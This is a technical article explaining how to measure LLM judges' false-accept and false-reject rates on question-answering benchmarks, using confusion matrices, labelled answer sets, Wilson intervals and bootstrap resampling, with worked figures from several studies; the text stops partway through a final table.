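# Measuring the Error Rates of LLM Judges with Confusion Matrices on Question-Answering Data

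## What it means for a judge to accept or reject an answer wrongly

Question-answering datasets test a language model by comparing its replies with the dataset's answers. For many years, a short program made the comparison by matching strings of characters. Increasingly, a second language model, called an *LLM judge* (LLM stands for large language model), makes the comparison. It reads the question, the dataset's answer and the reply, and marks the reply as correct or incorrect.

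LLM judges accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Both errors are easy to count when people have already determined which answers are correct. The counts usually go in a *confusion matrix*, a small table that compares the judge's verdicts with the answers' actual correctness. Researchers give the table's cells contradictory names and divide them by different totals, so it helps to define the terms carefully at the start.

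### The grading function

Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, write a grader as a function of three pieces of text:

f(question, candidate, reference) = 1 or 0

The *candidate answer* is the reply under test, and the *reference answer* is the one the dataset gives as true. An output of 1 accepts the candidate and an output of 0 rejects it. If a dataset lists several references for a question, the candidate normally needs to agree with only one. The definition allows f to be a language model, a string-matching program or a person with an answer sheet, since all three can take the same inputs and give the same kind of output. An LLM judge consists of a model and a prompt. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a prompt listing the question, the references and the candidate, and asked for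 a Yes or a No.

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example question "Which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics?" The reference answer is "Salt Lake City". The correct candidate is "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City", and the wrong candidate is "Denver".

The reference is an input to the judge, like the question and the candidate answer, so the verdict should depend on it. If the dataset wrongly gave "Denver" as the reference, a judge that followed its instructions would accept "Denver". *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case by replacing references with wrong ones and having thirteen judge models grade against the replacements. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacements cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 98.5%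 to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell especially far on candidates that agreed with the wrong reference, because the judges often rejected them anyway. Evidently, what a model learned in training can affect its verdict even when the comparison should not require that knowledge.

### Why string matching gave way

The standard grading program before LLM judges was *exact match*. It lowercases both answers, strips punctuation and articles, and accepts the candidate only if what remains is identical to a reference. It would accept "salt lake city" and reject the full sentence about Salt Lake City. This strictness did limited harm while question-answering systems returned short phrases, but it became a serious problem once they wrote sentences.

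*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compares exact match with human judgement on twelve systems' answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement when its prompt contained no worked examples. Across all the systems, exact match rejected 493 answers that the human checkers accepted. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as the reference answer in different words. Another fifth came from questions for which the dataset listed only some of the acceptable answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as a year instead of a full date.

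Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap for an older system that looks up passages and returns short answers, which scored 59.2% by exact match and 68.9% by human judgement. Their labelled answers from this system and four LLM-based ones form the EVOUNA dataset, which later studies have reused. For the LLM-based systems they loosened the rule to *containment*, which accepts any candidate that contains a reference answer. Containment accepts the sentence about Salt Lake City, but it would also accept "Denver, not Salt Lake City". The shares they publish for Natural Questions imply that string matching rejected about 20% of the correct answers and accepted about 4% of the wrong ones.

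Crude attempts to fix this by comparing meanings did badly. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in a neural network's internal representation, accepted roughly half of the wrong answers in the same data. The LLM judges of the time were not clearly better than string matching. GPT-3.5 also rejected about 20% of the correct answers, and it accepted about 12% of the wrong ones, three times the share for string matching. Wang and colleagues trace much of its tendency to reject correct answers to those from Bing Chat, whose extra material and odd formatting probably disrupted the judge. Without the Bing Chat answers, it rejected about 14% of the correct ones. In Kamalloo and colleagues' tests, using InstructGPT as the judge reduced the 493 wrongly rejected answers to 149. But they also picked out 47 wrong answers from InstructGPT that contained unsupported claims. As the judge,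 InstructGPT accepted 30 of them, and GPT-4 accepted 9.

In more recent figures, the LLM judge does better than both kinds of string matching. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, drew a new sample from EVOUNA, had annotators look up the facts for 400 of the answers, and compared several graders. Their LLM judge was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a yes-or-no prompt.

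| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Containment | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| LLM judge | 19.8% | 2.7% |

The judge still rejected a fifth of the correct answers, which looks poor for a 2026 model. Part of the reason is that Feng and colleagues counted any factually right answer as correct, whereas the judge saw only the references, which have gaps. They estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA's original labels mark as incorrect are true. Rejecting one of these is a mistake if the standard is factual truth, but not if it is agreement with the reference. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard the labels follow, and that depends on how the researchers built the labelled answers.

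Mathematics still uses string matching, in rule-based checkers that also apply rules for numbers and notation. Like plain string matching, these checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that one such checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none among 500 items. In one case it rejected 0.028672 because the reference was written as the equal fraction 448/15625. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), rule-based checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general-science questions, where the form of the answers varies more.

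### The four outcomes

A candidate is either correct or wrong, and the judge either accepts or rejects it. With the truth in the rows and the verdict in the columns, the Olympics example fills the matrix like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer: "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City." | True accept (TA) | False reject (FR) |
| Wrong answer: "Denver" | False accept (FA) | True reject (TR) |

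Exact match lands in the top right cell on the first candidate, for the reason given above. To land in the bottom left cell, a judge would have to accept "Denver", which looks nothing like the reference, but judges do make comparable errors. One EVOUNA question asks for the first chief minister of West Bengal, and the reference is Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. GPT-3.5 accepted a candidate that named Bidhan Chandra Roy.

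False accepts give credit for wrong answers and make the system under test look better than it is, while false rejects deny credit for right answers and make it look worse.

An answer's row in the confusion matrix has to be settled before the judge gives its verdict, and the right row is not always obvious. For example, "Utah" is accurate as an answer to the Olympics question, but the question asked for a city. Yao and Barbosa would class it as an answer that the reference entails but that carries less information, and their main scheme counts such answers as correct. A stricter annotator would put "Utah" in the bottom row, which would make the judge's acceptance of it a false accept. Inputs written to win acceptance without attempting an answer need a separate count.

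### Two rates and their complements

Each error rate divides one cell by the total of its row:

- False-reject rate: FRR = FR / (TA + FR), the share of correct answers that the judge rejects.
- False-accept rate: FAR = FA / (FA + TR), the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, TA / (TA + FR), or 1 − FRR. *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, TR / (FA + TR), or 1 − FAR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses sensitivity and specificity to describe a judge, with human labels as the truth. Youden's J combines the two into a single figure, sensitivity + specificity − 1.

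A published matrix shows the arithmetic. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, had two of its authors rate GPT-4o's answers and compared an LLM judge with them. The original table has verdicts in the rows. Turned round, and with totals added, it reads as follows, in per cent of all answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 61.2 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
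| Wrong answer | 0.9 | 27.1 | 28.0 |

The false-reject rate is 10.8 / 72.0, or 15.0%, and the false-accept rate is 0.9 / 28.0, or 3.2%, so sensitivity is 85.0% and specificity is 96.8%. This judge is strict. In a typical case from the study, it may reject an answer that is consistent with the facts but underspecified, while a human rater would accept it.

The same cell can yield other percentages, which are easily confused. The 10.8 is a percentage of all answers. As a share of the judge's rejections, it would be 10.8 / 37.9, or 28.5%. All three figures describe the same wrongly rejected answers, and published work uses each kind. The 52 false rejects among 500 mathematics items are 10.4% of all items, which understates the false-reject rate if any of the 500 answers were wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. That is a share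 of rejections, and it can't be used on its own to work out what fraction of the correct answers the checker rejected.

Precision, which is often reported with sensitivity (under the name *recall*), needs the same caution. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct, TA / (TA + FA), so it is calculated from a single column of the matrix. In the legal example it is 98.6%. A judge can have both high precision and a high false-accept rate if few of the candidate answers were wrong.

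### "False positive" can name either mistake

Most of the literature calls the errors false positives and false negatives, terms from medical testing. These terms are ambiguous here because researchers don't agree on what counts as a positive.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses "positive" to mean correct, so a false positive is a wrong solution that the judge accepted. False positives made up roughly 60% to 65% of the errors of its three best judges. *Beyond Case Law* and *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* use the same convention.

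When a judge looks for faults, "positive" tends to mean that a fault is present. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) plants superseded clauses in answers and counts a false positive when the judge reports a fault in a correct answer. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, judges look for violations in a model's responses, and a false negative is a violation that the judge misses.

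This difference can reverse how a result is read. In one setting of *UDHRBench*, a judge model called Fanar has about fourteen false negatives for every false positive. These false negatives are responses that it passed but should have flagged, so Fanar is too lenient, like the small judges in *SLMJury*, whose errors were mostly false positives. A reader used to question answering would take the same ratio as a sign of an extremely strict judge.

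The terms from here on are therefore *false accept* and *false reject*. They name what the judge did, and they do not depend on which class a researcher calls positive. The other vocabularies translate as follows:

| Work | "Positive" means | Name for a false accept | Name for a false reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLMJury* | correct | false positive | false negative |
| *Beyond Case Law* | correct | false positive | false negative |
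| *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* | fault | false negative | false positive |
| *UDHRBench* | violation | false negative | false positive |
| Feng and colleagues | not used | lenient error | strict error |

If "positive" means a fault, sensitivity and specificity swap, as do false positives and false negatives. Sensitivity is then the share of faults that the judge catches, which is specificity under the definitions above.

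## Building a set of answers whose correctness is known

To fill in a confusion matrix, researchers need candidate answers they already know to be correct or wrong. They can have these answers written for the purpose, or collect the answers that models give in an ordinary test and ask people to mark them. Both methods produce a *labelled set*, which some researchers call a golden set or a calibration set.

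### Writing the answers to order

Liu and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of six datasets: TriviaQA (quiz questions), SQuAD (questions about a passage), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), GSM8K (school mathematics), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For each of the 600 questions, they gave GPT-4o the reference and had it write one correct answer and one wrong answer.

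In TriviaQA, SQuAD and HotpotQA, where the references are short phrases, GPT-4o had to put the exact phrase into a full sentence. In the other three datasets it reworded the reference slightly. For the wrong answers, it had to write something plausible that belonged to the same context as the reference but clearly differed from it in meaning and form. It could not use synonyms, spelling variants or other names for the same thing.

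This design lets researchers give both rows the same number of answers and the same questions, without anyone having to label the answers. But the labels reflect only what the researchers asked GPT-4o to write, and Liu and colleagues report no human check of the 1,200 answers. If GPT-4o changed the meaning of a reference answer while rewording it, a wrong answer is labeled correct, and the judge is counted as wrong for rejecting it.

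The opposite error can happen when a question has more than one right answer, because an answer labeled wrong may be right. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, encountered this problem while testing systems that look up documents before they answer. GPT-5.2 wrote a plausible wrong answer to each question in a set from Natural Questions, and GPT-5-mini, with web search, checked whether that answer might be valid. It flagged 229 answers, about a fifth, so Korn dropped those questions and kept the other 921. No person reviewed the flags, so the fraction is rough, but it is large enough that skipping the check is a concern.

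### Labelling answers that models gave

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) collected real answers by putting 400 random TriviaQA questions to nine models: six versions of Llama 2, two of Mistral 7B, and GPT-4 Turbo. People graded the answers as teachers would grade an exam, accepting anything that meant the same as one of the reference answers. Correct extra information did not count against an answer, but the graders marked underspecified answers, such as "December" for "December 20", as incorrect.

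To see how consistent human labels are, Thakur and colleagues had three people mark the same 1,200 answers and used the majority vote as the label. On average, each person agreed with the majority on 98.5% of the answers. The researchers considered this high enough to use a single annotator for everything else.

The 98.5% slightly overstates how often the three people agreed, because each person's vote counts toward the majority. With three people and two possible marks, any disagreement leaves exactly one person outvoted, so an average dissent of 1.5% means that the three disagreed on about 4.4% of the answers and that any two of them agreed on about 97%. The 1,200 answers also came from only two models, one of which was not among the nine. Still, the agreement is very high. Thakur and colleagues chose short factual questions to achieve this, and agreement may well be lower on questions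 with longer or vaguer answers.

| | Written to order | Collected and labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600, from six datasets | 400, from TriviaQA |
| Source of the answers | GPT-4o | Nine models |
| Correct answers | 600 | 2,511 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 1,089 |
| Basis of the labels | The instruction to GPT-4o | Human marking, mostly by one person per answer |

The counts of right and wrong answers follow from the scores that the human annotators gave each model. The main drawback of this design is that the researchers can't choose the mix. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, gave only 34 wrong answers, which is very few for estimating how often a judge accepts its mistakes.

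In return, the wrong answers are mistakes that models actually make, including near misses. Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type and found that GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, rejected 98.3% of those that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of the underspecified ones. Using a prompt to generate wrong answers that are "clearly distinct in meaning and form" will produce mostly the type that is easy to reject. I expect a false-accept rate measured on such answers to be lower than the rate in real use, but neither study graded both generated and real wrong answers to the same questions, so the size of the gap is unknown.

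### From questions to counts

The first step is choosing questions, and those with one clear answer make the later steps easier. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used correctness labels to study how much knowledge models have but fail to express. It kept questions about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer and a musician's record label. It left out questions about locations, where a city, a state and a country might all be acceptable. This avoids disputes like the one over "Utah", but the error rates then hold only for clear-cut questions.

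The candidate answers should resemble the ones the judge will grade in use. Thakur and colleagues told the chat models to reply in a few words, so their labelled set provides little evidence about a judge's error rates on long, chatty replies.

Annotators should see the question, the references and the candidate, but not the judge's verdict. Annotators who know the verdict may lean towards agreeing with it, which would hide the judge's errors. Thakur and colleagues' annotation guidelines follow this rule. They also let unsure annotators write "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", which sent the answer for further review.

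The annotators and the judge also need the same standard. The annotators in that study had the rule against underspecified answers, but the judge prompt for the main evaluation only asked whether the response was correct given the references. The missing rule may explain some of the judges' leniency towards underspecified answers. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because adding the guidelines to the prompt raised the strongest judges' agreement with people only slightly and made the weaker judges worse.

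Researchers should settle disputes between annotators before they look at any of the judge's verdicts. If they later re-check only the answers on which the judge and the label differ, they will correct labels that caused right verdicts to be counted as errors, but miss labels where the judge and the annotator made the same mistake. The judge's measured error rate will then be too low. Re-checking the disagreements is fair only if researchers also re-check a random sample of the agreements.

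The judge must stay fixed for the whole run, and its prompt should be checked for ambiguity. Liu and colleagues prompted the judge to output 1 if the input "aligns with the question" and 0 if it states an answer that differs from the reference. "Denver" arguably meets both conditions, since the question asks for a city and Denver is a city other than the reference answer. Any rewording of the prompt should be tested on answers outside the labelled set, because a prompt tuned on that set will show lower error rates there than on other answers.

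The model version matters because a provider can change the model behind an undated name. Liu and colleagues give dated versions for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1, but not for GPT-3.5-turbo. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0.7, so a second run could give some different verdicts. The temperature can't always be set to zero. Korn used GPT-5-mini, which accepts only a temperature of 1.0, and the remaining setting to fix was how much the model reasons before it answers. The order of the reference answers can also matter. Llama 2 7B changed its verdict on "Granite City" as a name for Aberdeen when Thakur and colleagues shuffled the list.

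The researchers then run the judge once on every answer, save the raw output, and count each answer in the matrix cell for its label and verdict. If a program handles some answers first, the matrix describes the program and the judge together. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, called their judge only when exact match had failed.

### When correct answers are rare

Random sampling works badly when nearly all the answers belong to one class. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three small models, and wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1. A random sample of 1,000 answers for human checking would have included only about 16 correct ones, far too few to measure a false-reject rate.

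On the spouse questions, 669 answers matched the reference exactly, and the researchers counted these as correct without checking them. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accepted 2,887 of the remaining answers and rejected 311,324. The researchers then sampled 135 answers from each group and checked them by hand. They found that 129 of the 135 accepted answers were correct and that none of the 135 rejected answers were.

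Each checked answer has to stand for all the unchecked ones with the same verdict. If the judge accepted N answers and people found a share p of the checked ones correct, the estimates are:

- True accepts: N × p, or about 2,757 here, plus the 669 exact matches.
- False accepts: N × (1 − p), or about 130.

The same calculation on the rejected answers gives the estimates for false and true rejects. The result looks very different from the raw sample:

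| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, in the sample | 129 | 0 |
| Wrong answers, in the sample | 6 | 135 |
| Correct answers, scaled up | 3,426 | 0 |
| Wrong answers, scaled up | 130 | 311,324 |

The raw sample would give a false-accept rate of 6 / 141, or 4.3%. The scaled counts give 130 / 311,454, or 0.04%, about a hundred times lower. The raw figure is too high because people checked one in 21 of the accepted answers but only one in 2,306 of the rejected ones, so the sample contains far too many wrong answers that the judge accepted relative to those it rejected. Precision is unaffected because it uses only the accepted answers, which all had the same chance of being checked.

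When researchers choose how many correct and wrong answers to include, as in the set GPT-4o wrote, the error rates are sound, but precision means little because it depends on that choice.

Large weights also make the estimates fragile. If one of the 135 rejected answers had been correct, it would have counted as 2,306 false rejects and raised the false-reject rate from zero to about 40%. Gekhman and colleagues found no such case in 540 rejections across all four kinds of question, and they conclude that the judge almost never rejects a correct answer. That is plausible for questions about names, but the sample alone can't rule out thousands of wrongly rejected answers. It would be better to check more of the rejected answers that resemble the reference, such as those with the same surname, and to weight that group separately.

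### Answers and verdicts that fit no cell

Judges sometimes return neither an acceptance nor a rejection. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B occasionally gave an empty value, which they marked "incorrect". They may have treated the output as a rejection or counted it as a mistake by the judge. If the answer being judged was correct, the output is a false rejection under both readings. If the answer was wrong, the output is a correct rejection under the first reading and a false acceptance under the second. The published counts list 502 of the 600 wrong answers as accepted by this model, and it is unclear whether that number includes empty outputs.

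The way researchers count unreadable outputs can change a judge's error rate noticeably. Suppose a judge sees 100 wrong answers, accepts 10, rejects 80 and gives unreadable outputs for the other 10. Its false-accept rate is 10% if unreadable outputs count as rejections, 20% if they count as errors, and 11.1% if the researchers drop them. The most useful rule is to treat them as the scoring program does in practice. If the program gives credit only for a readable "correct", an unreadable output counts as a rejection. The number of unreadable outputs belongs in the results in any case.

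The prompt causes some of these outputs. In the longest prompt they tried, Thakur and colleagues told the judge to output only "correct" or "incorrect", but then said it could write "maybe correct" when unsure. Gekhman and colleagues gave their judge two extra grades for problem cases, one for a reference of the wrong type, such as a spouse who is not a person, and one for a failed self-check. When an answer got a labelling error, they removed the whole question, because removing only that answer might have distorted the rest.

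Candidate answers can also be hard to label. A model may refuse to answer, or offer two answers without choosing. Gekhman and colleagues told their judge to ignore hedging phrases such as "it is possible that" and grade the name that followed. Thakur and colleagues counted "I do not know" as incorrect. Both rules are reasonable, but another researcher could choose different ones and place the same reply in a different row of the confusion matrix.

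Korn put such replies in separate categories. The systems in that study answered from collections of documents, some of which contained a planted false document, and GPT-5-mini sorted the replies into seven categories. The study checked this sorting against human labels for 384 replies. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall for each category.

| Category | Human labels | Judge's labels | Both agree |
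|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 210 | 199 | 189 |
| Correct, and flags the conflicting evidence | 16 | 33 | 16 |
| Leans towards the correct answer | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Gives several answers without choosing | 56 | 63 | 47 |
| Leans towards a wrong answer | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong and confident | 57 | 61 | 55 |
| No answer | 29 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 384 | 384 | 332 |

The judge and the human labels agreed on 332 replies, or 86.5%. Korn then merged the two "leans towards" categories into plain correct and incorrect, leaving five categories. Six more replies then counted as agreements, which raised the rate to 88.0%. According to Korn, the 17 replies that the judge wrongly credited with flagging a conflict were mostly ordinary correct answers. If all 17 were, merging that category into correct as well would raise agreement to 92.4% without any change in the judge. Agreement rates are therefore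 comparable only between studies that use the same categories.

Forcing these replies into two rows would cause a bigger problem. Under the human labels, 239 replies fall in one of the correct categories and 60 in one of the wrong ones, while 85 either gave no answer or did not choose. If all 85 went into the row for wrong answers, they would outnumber the real wrong answers, and the false-accept rate would mostly measure how the judge treats hedges and refusals. Giving them a separate row is safer.

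### When the label is wrong

In a confusion matrix, every mismatch counts as the judge's error, including those caused by a bad reference or a careless annotator. For example, Liu and colleagues list among GPT-3.5-turbo's failures as a judge a TruthfulQA question on whether you can marry your cousin in Australia. The reference answer was "No", and the judge took such marriages to be allowed. Australian law does allow them, so the reference was wrong.

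Label errors matter most for the best judges, which make few errors of their own. In the same study, o1 rejected 9 of the 600 correct answers and accepted 5 of the 600 wrong ones. Fourteen wrong labels among the 1,200 unchecked answers would be enough to account for all of these errors. A wrong label can also hide a judge's error. GPT-4o both wrote the answers and served as one of the judges. If one of its rewordings changed an answer's meaning, it might well miss the change when grading, and the matrix would record its verdict as correct.

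Even random label errors do uneven damage. Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong in each class, and that the set has C truly correct answers and W truly wrong ones. A perfect judge would then appear to have a false-accept rate of

eC / (eC + (1 − e)W)

because some correct answers carry the label "wrong", and the judge rightly accepts them. A single annotator in the study by Thakur and colleagues differed from the majority 1.5% of the time. If 1.5% of all their labels were wrong, a perfect judge would show a false-accept rate of about 3.5% and a false-reject rate of only 0.6%, since the set has more than twice as many correct answers as wrong ones. On GPT-4 Turbo's answers alone, where 366 labels say correct and 34 say wrong, the apparent false-accept rate would be about 16%. The better the model under test, the more carefully people need to check the few answers they have marked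 as wrong.

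## From counts to error rates and their uncertainty

Liu and colleagues published the full counts for their seven judges, so readers can recalculate every rate. In the clean condition, where the judge grades ordinary answers, the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 had a false-reject rate of 9/600, or 1.5%, and a false-accept rate of 5/600, or 0.8%.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted 541 correct answers and rejected 59, which gives a false-reject rate of 9.8%. It accepted 17 wrong answers and rejected 583, for a false-accept rate of 2.8%.

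These figures are estimates. Another 600 questions from the same datasets would give slightly different counts, and a rate based on five errors could change a lot.

### An interval for each rate

The Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty. For x errors among n answers, with p = x / n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

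For 5 errors in 600, the interval is centred at 1.15% with a half-width of 0.79 percentage points, so it runs from about 0.4% to 1.9%. The measured rate of 0.8% is closer to the lower end, as expected for a rate that can't fall below zero.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.1% to 1.6% for the same counts. Its normal approximation is poor when errors are few, and with no errors the interval has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations for similar reasons. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared interval methods, scoring each by its width plus a penalty for missing the true value. At 95% confidence, the penalty is 40 times the distance of the miss. Wilson and a Bayesian method called Jeffreys scored best on simulated yes-or-no data.

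The table shows error rates with Wilson intervals, calculated from Liu and colleagues' counts. All seven judges are old by late-2026 standards, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

| Judge | Version or first release | Correct answers rejected | FRR (95% interval) | Wrong answers accepted | FAR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 66 | 11.0% (8.7–13.8) | 63 | 10.5% (8.3–13.2) |
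| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 59 | 9.8% (7.7–12.5) | 17 | 2.8% (1.8–4.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 64 | 10.7% (8.4–13.4) | 502 | 83.7% (80.5–86.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 14 | 2.3% (1.4–3.9) | 4 | 0.7% (0.3–1.7) |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 13 | 2.2% (1.3–3.7) | 7 | 1.2% (0.6–2.4) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 9 | 1.5% (0.8–2.8) | 5 | 0.8% (0.4–1.9) |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 15 | 2.5% (1.5–4.1) | 13 | 2.2% (1.3–3.7) |

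Llama accepted most answers whether they were right or wrong. Its Youden's J is only 0.06, so its verdict says almost nothing about correctness.

Two judges can have different error rates even when their intervals overlap. The false-accept intervals of o1 and GPT-3.5-turbo overlap slightly, but both judges graded the same 600 wrong answers, so they can be compared answer by answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares judges with McNemar's test, which uses only the answers where exactly one of the two judges is wrong. If o1 and GPT-3.5-turbo never accepted the same wrong answer, 17 of these errors would be GPT-3.5-turbo's and 5 would be o1's. Two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time. Any shared errors would make the split more uneven, so o1's rate is very probably lower.

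By the same reasoning, the counts are too close to rank the three newer OpenAI judges. Their largest gap is in false rejects, with 14 for GPT-4o-mini and 9 for o1. Even if GPT-4o-mini made all nine of o1's false rejects and five more, all five extra errors would fall on the same judge by chance about 6% of the time.

### How many answers a low error rate needs

A judge that accepts none of 100 wrong answers could still have a true false-accept rate well above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n wrong answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3 / n, which is known as the rule of three. Zero errors in 100 therefore rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower rates. The Wilson interval for the same result reaches 3.7%, mainly because it is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at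 the upper end.

The next table shows how many answers a researcher needs to conclude, with the same one-sided 95% confidence, that an error rate is below 1%. The last column gives the chance that a judge with a true rate of 0.5% would pass.

| Errors found | Answers needed | Chance that a judge with a 0.5% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
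| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The smallest test takes the least work, but a judge with half the allowed error rate would usually fail it. The researcher also has to choose the number of answers in advance, because adding answers after each error until the result looks good would make the stated confidence false.

None of the seven judges meets the 1% limit for false accepts. With 600 wrong answers, a judge could falsely accept at most one and still pass, and the best judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted four.

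These numbers apply to one row of the matrix, so bounding a false-accept rate requires at least 299 *wrong* answers. If the model under test is right 70% of the time, that takes about 1,000 answers in total. Thakur and colleagues' labelled set has 34 wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Even if a judge had rejected all of them, its false-accept rate could still be as high as about 8%.

### What a pooled rate conceals

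The rates above pool six datasets, each with 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, but the counts vary a great deal between datasets. In this table, "rejected" is the number of correct answers rejected and "accepted" is the number of wrong answers accepted, each out of 100.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5-turbo: rejected | GPT-3.5-turbo: accepted | Mistral 7B: rejected | Mistral 7B: accepted | Gemma 3 12B: rejected | Gemma 3 12B: accepted |
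|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 | 8 | 54 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| HotpotQA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| SQuAD | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| StrategyQA | 18 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| TruthfulQA | 23 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 23 correct answers on TruthfulQA and 2 on SQuAD. The Wilson intervals for its false-reject rates, 16% to 32% and 0.6% to 7%, are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Its pooled false-reject rate of 9.8% is too low for TruthfulQA and too high for SQuAD.

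Mistral is a more extreme case. On the school mathematics in GSM8K, it accepted 46 correct answers and 37 wrong ones, which is not much better than guessing. On StrategyQA it accepted no wrong answers. Without GSM8K, its false-reject rate falls from 11.0% to 2.4% and its false-accept rate from 10.5% to 5.2%. By contrast, 11 of Gemma's 13 false accepts came from TriviaQA.

A pooled rate is an average weighted by the number of answers from each dataset. Liu and colleagues gave every dataset equal weight, which is reasonable for a general test but probably doesn't match any particular use. The GSM8K row is the right one for grading mathematics answers, and someone with a known mix of questions can reweight the rows to match it.

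Smaller groups have wider intervals. On every dataset, o1 made at most three errors of each kind, and with 100 answers per group these counts are too small to show where it is weakest. Looking at many groups also produces some extreme results by chance. Seven judges, six datasets and two kinds of error give 84 rates, and about four of their 95% intervals would miss the true value even if the method worked perfectly.

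### When several answers share a question

The Wilson formula assumes that the answers are independent. This is reasonable for each of Liu and colleagues' rates, because each question supplied one correct answer and one wrong one, and so counts only once in each rate. The assumption is poor for a set like Thakur and colleagues', where nine models answered the same 400 questions. If a reference is ambiguous, a judge may make the same mistake on several of the nine answers, and those errors together provide little more evidence than a single error would.

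A rough correction for correlated errors divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same question. With 100 questions and nine wrong answers to each, a correlation of 0.5 reduces 900 answers to the equivalent of 180. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which also account for correlation within groups but don't require groups of equal size. A group can also include several questions, such as SQuAD questions about the same passage.

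Another solution is to resample the questions, a form of *bootstrap*:

1. Draw questions at random from the labelled set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. For each question drawn, keep all its answers, with their labels and verdicts. A question drawn twice counts twice.
3. Calculate both error rates from the resulting matrix.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each rate as the interval.

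*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of how models reason under an output length limit, uses this approach with 4,000 resamples. It draws questions separately within each combination of subject and difficulty, so every resample has the original mix. It also uses the same resampled questions for all methods it compares, which is useful for comparing judges too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) likewise resamples whole items when it measures how often judges change their verdicts.

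When a judge makes no errors, the bootstrap has the same flaw as the normal approximation, because every resample also has no errors and so the interval has zero width. The rule of three is safer here, with the number of questions as n. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that intervals based on clustered standard errors also had incorrect coverage when data were scarce.

### Which total the percentage uses

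An interval is meaningful only if the denominator is known, and published audits often leave it unclear. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, trained a model to use search and calculators and relied on LLM judges to score its answers. To check the judges, they examined 100 verdicts from each of three models on GSM8K by hand. They report these false positive and false negative rates, with "positive" meaning correct:

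| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
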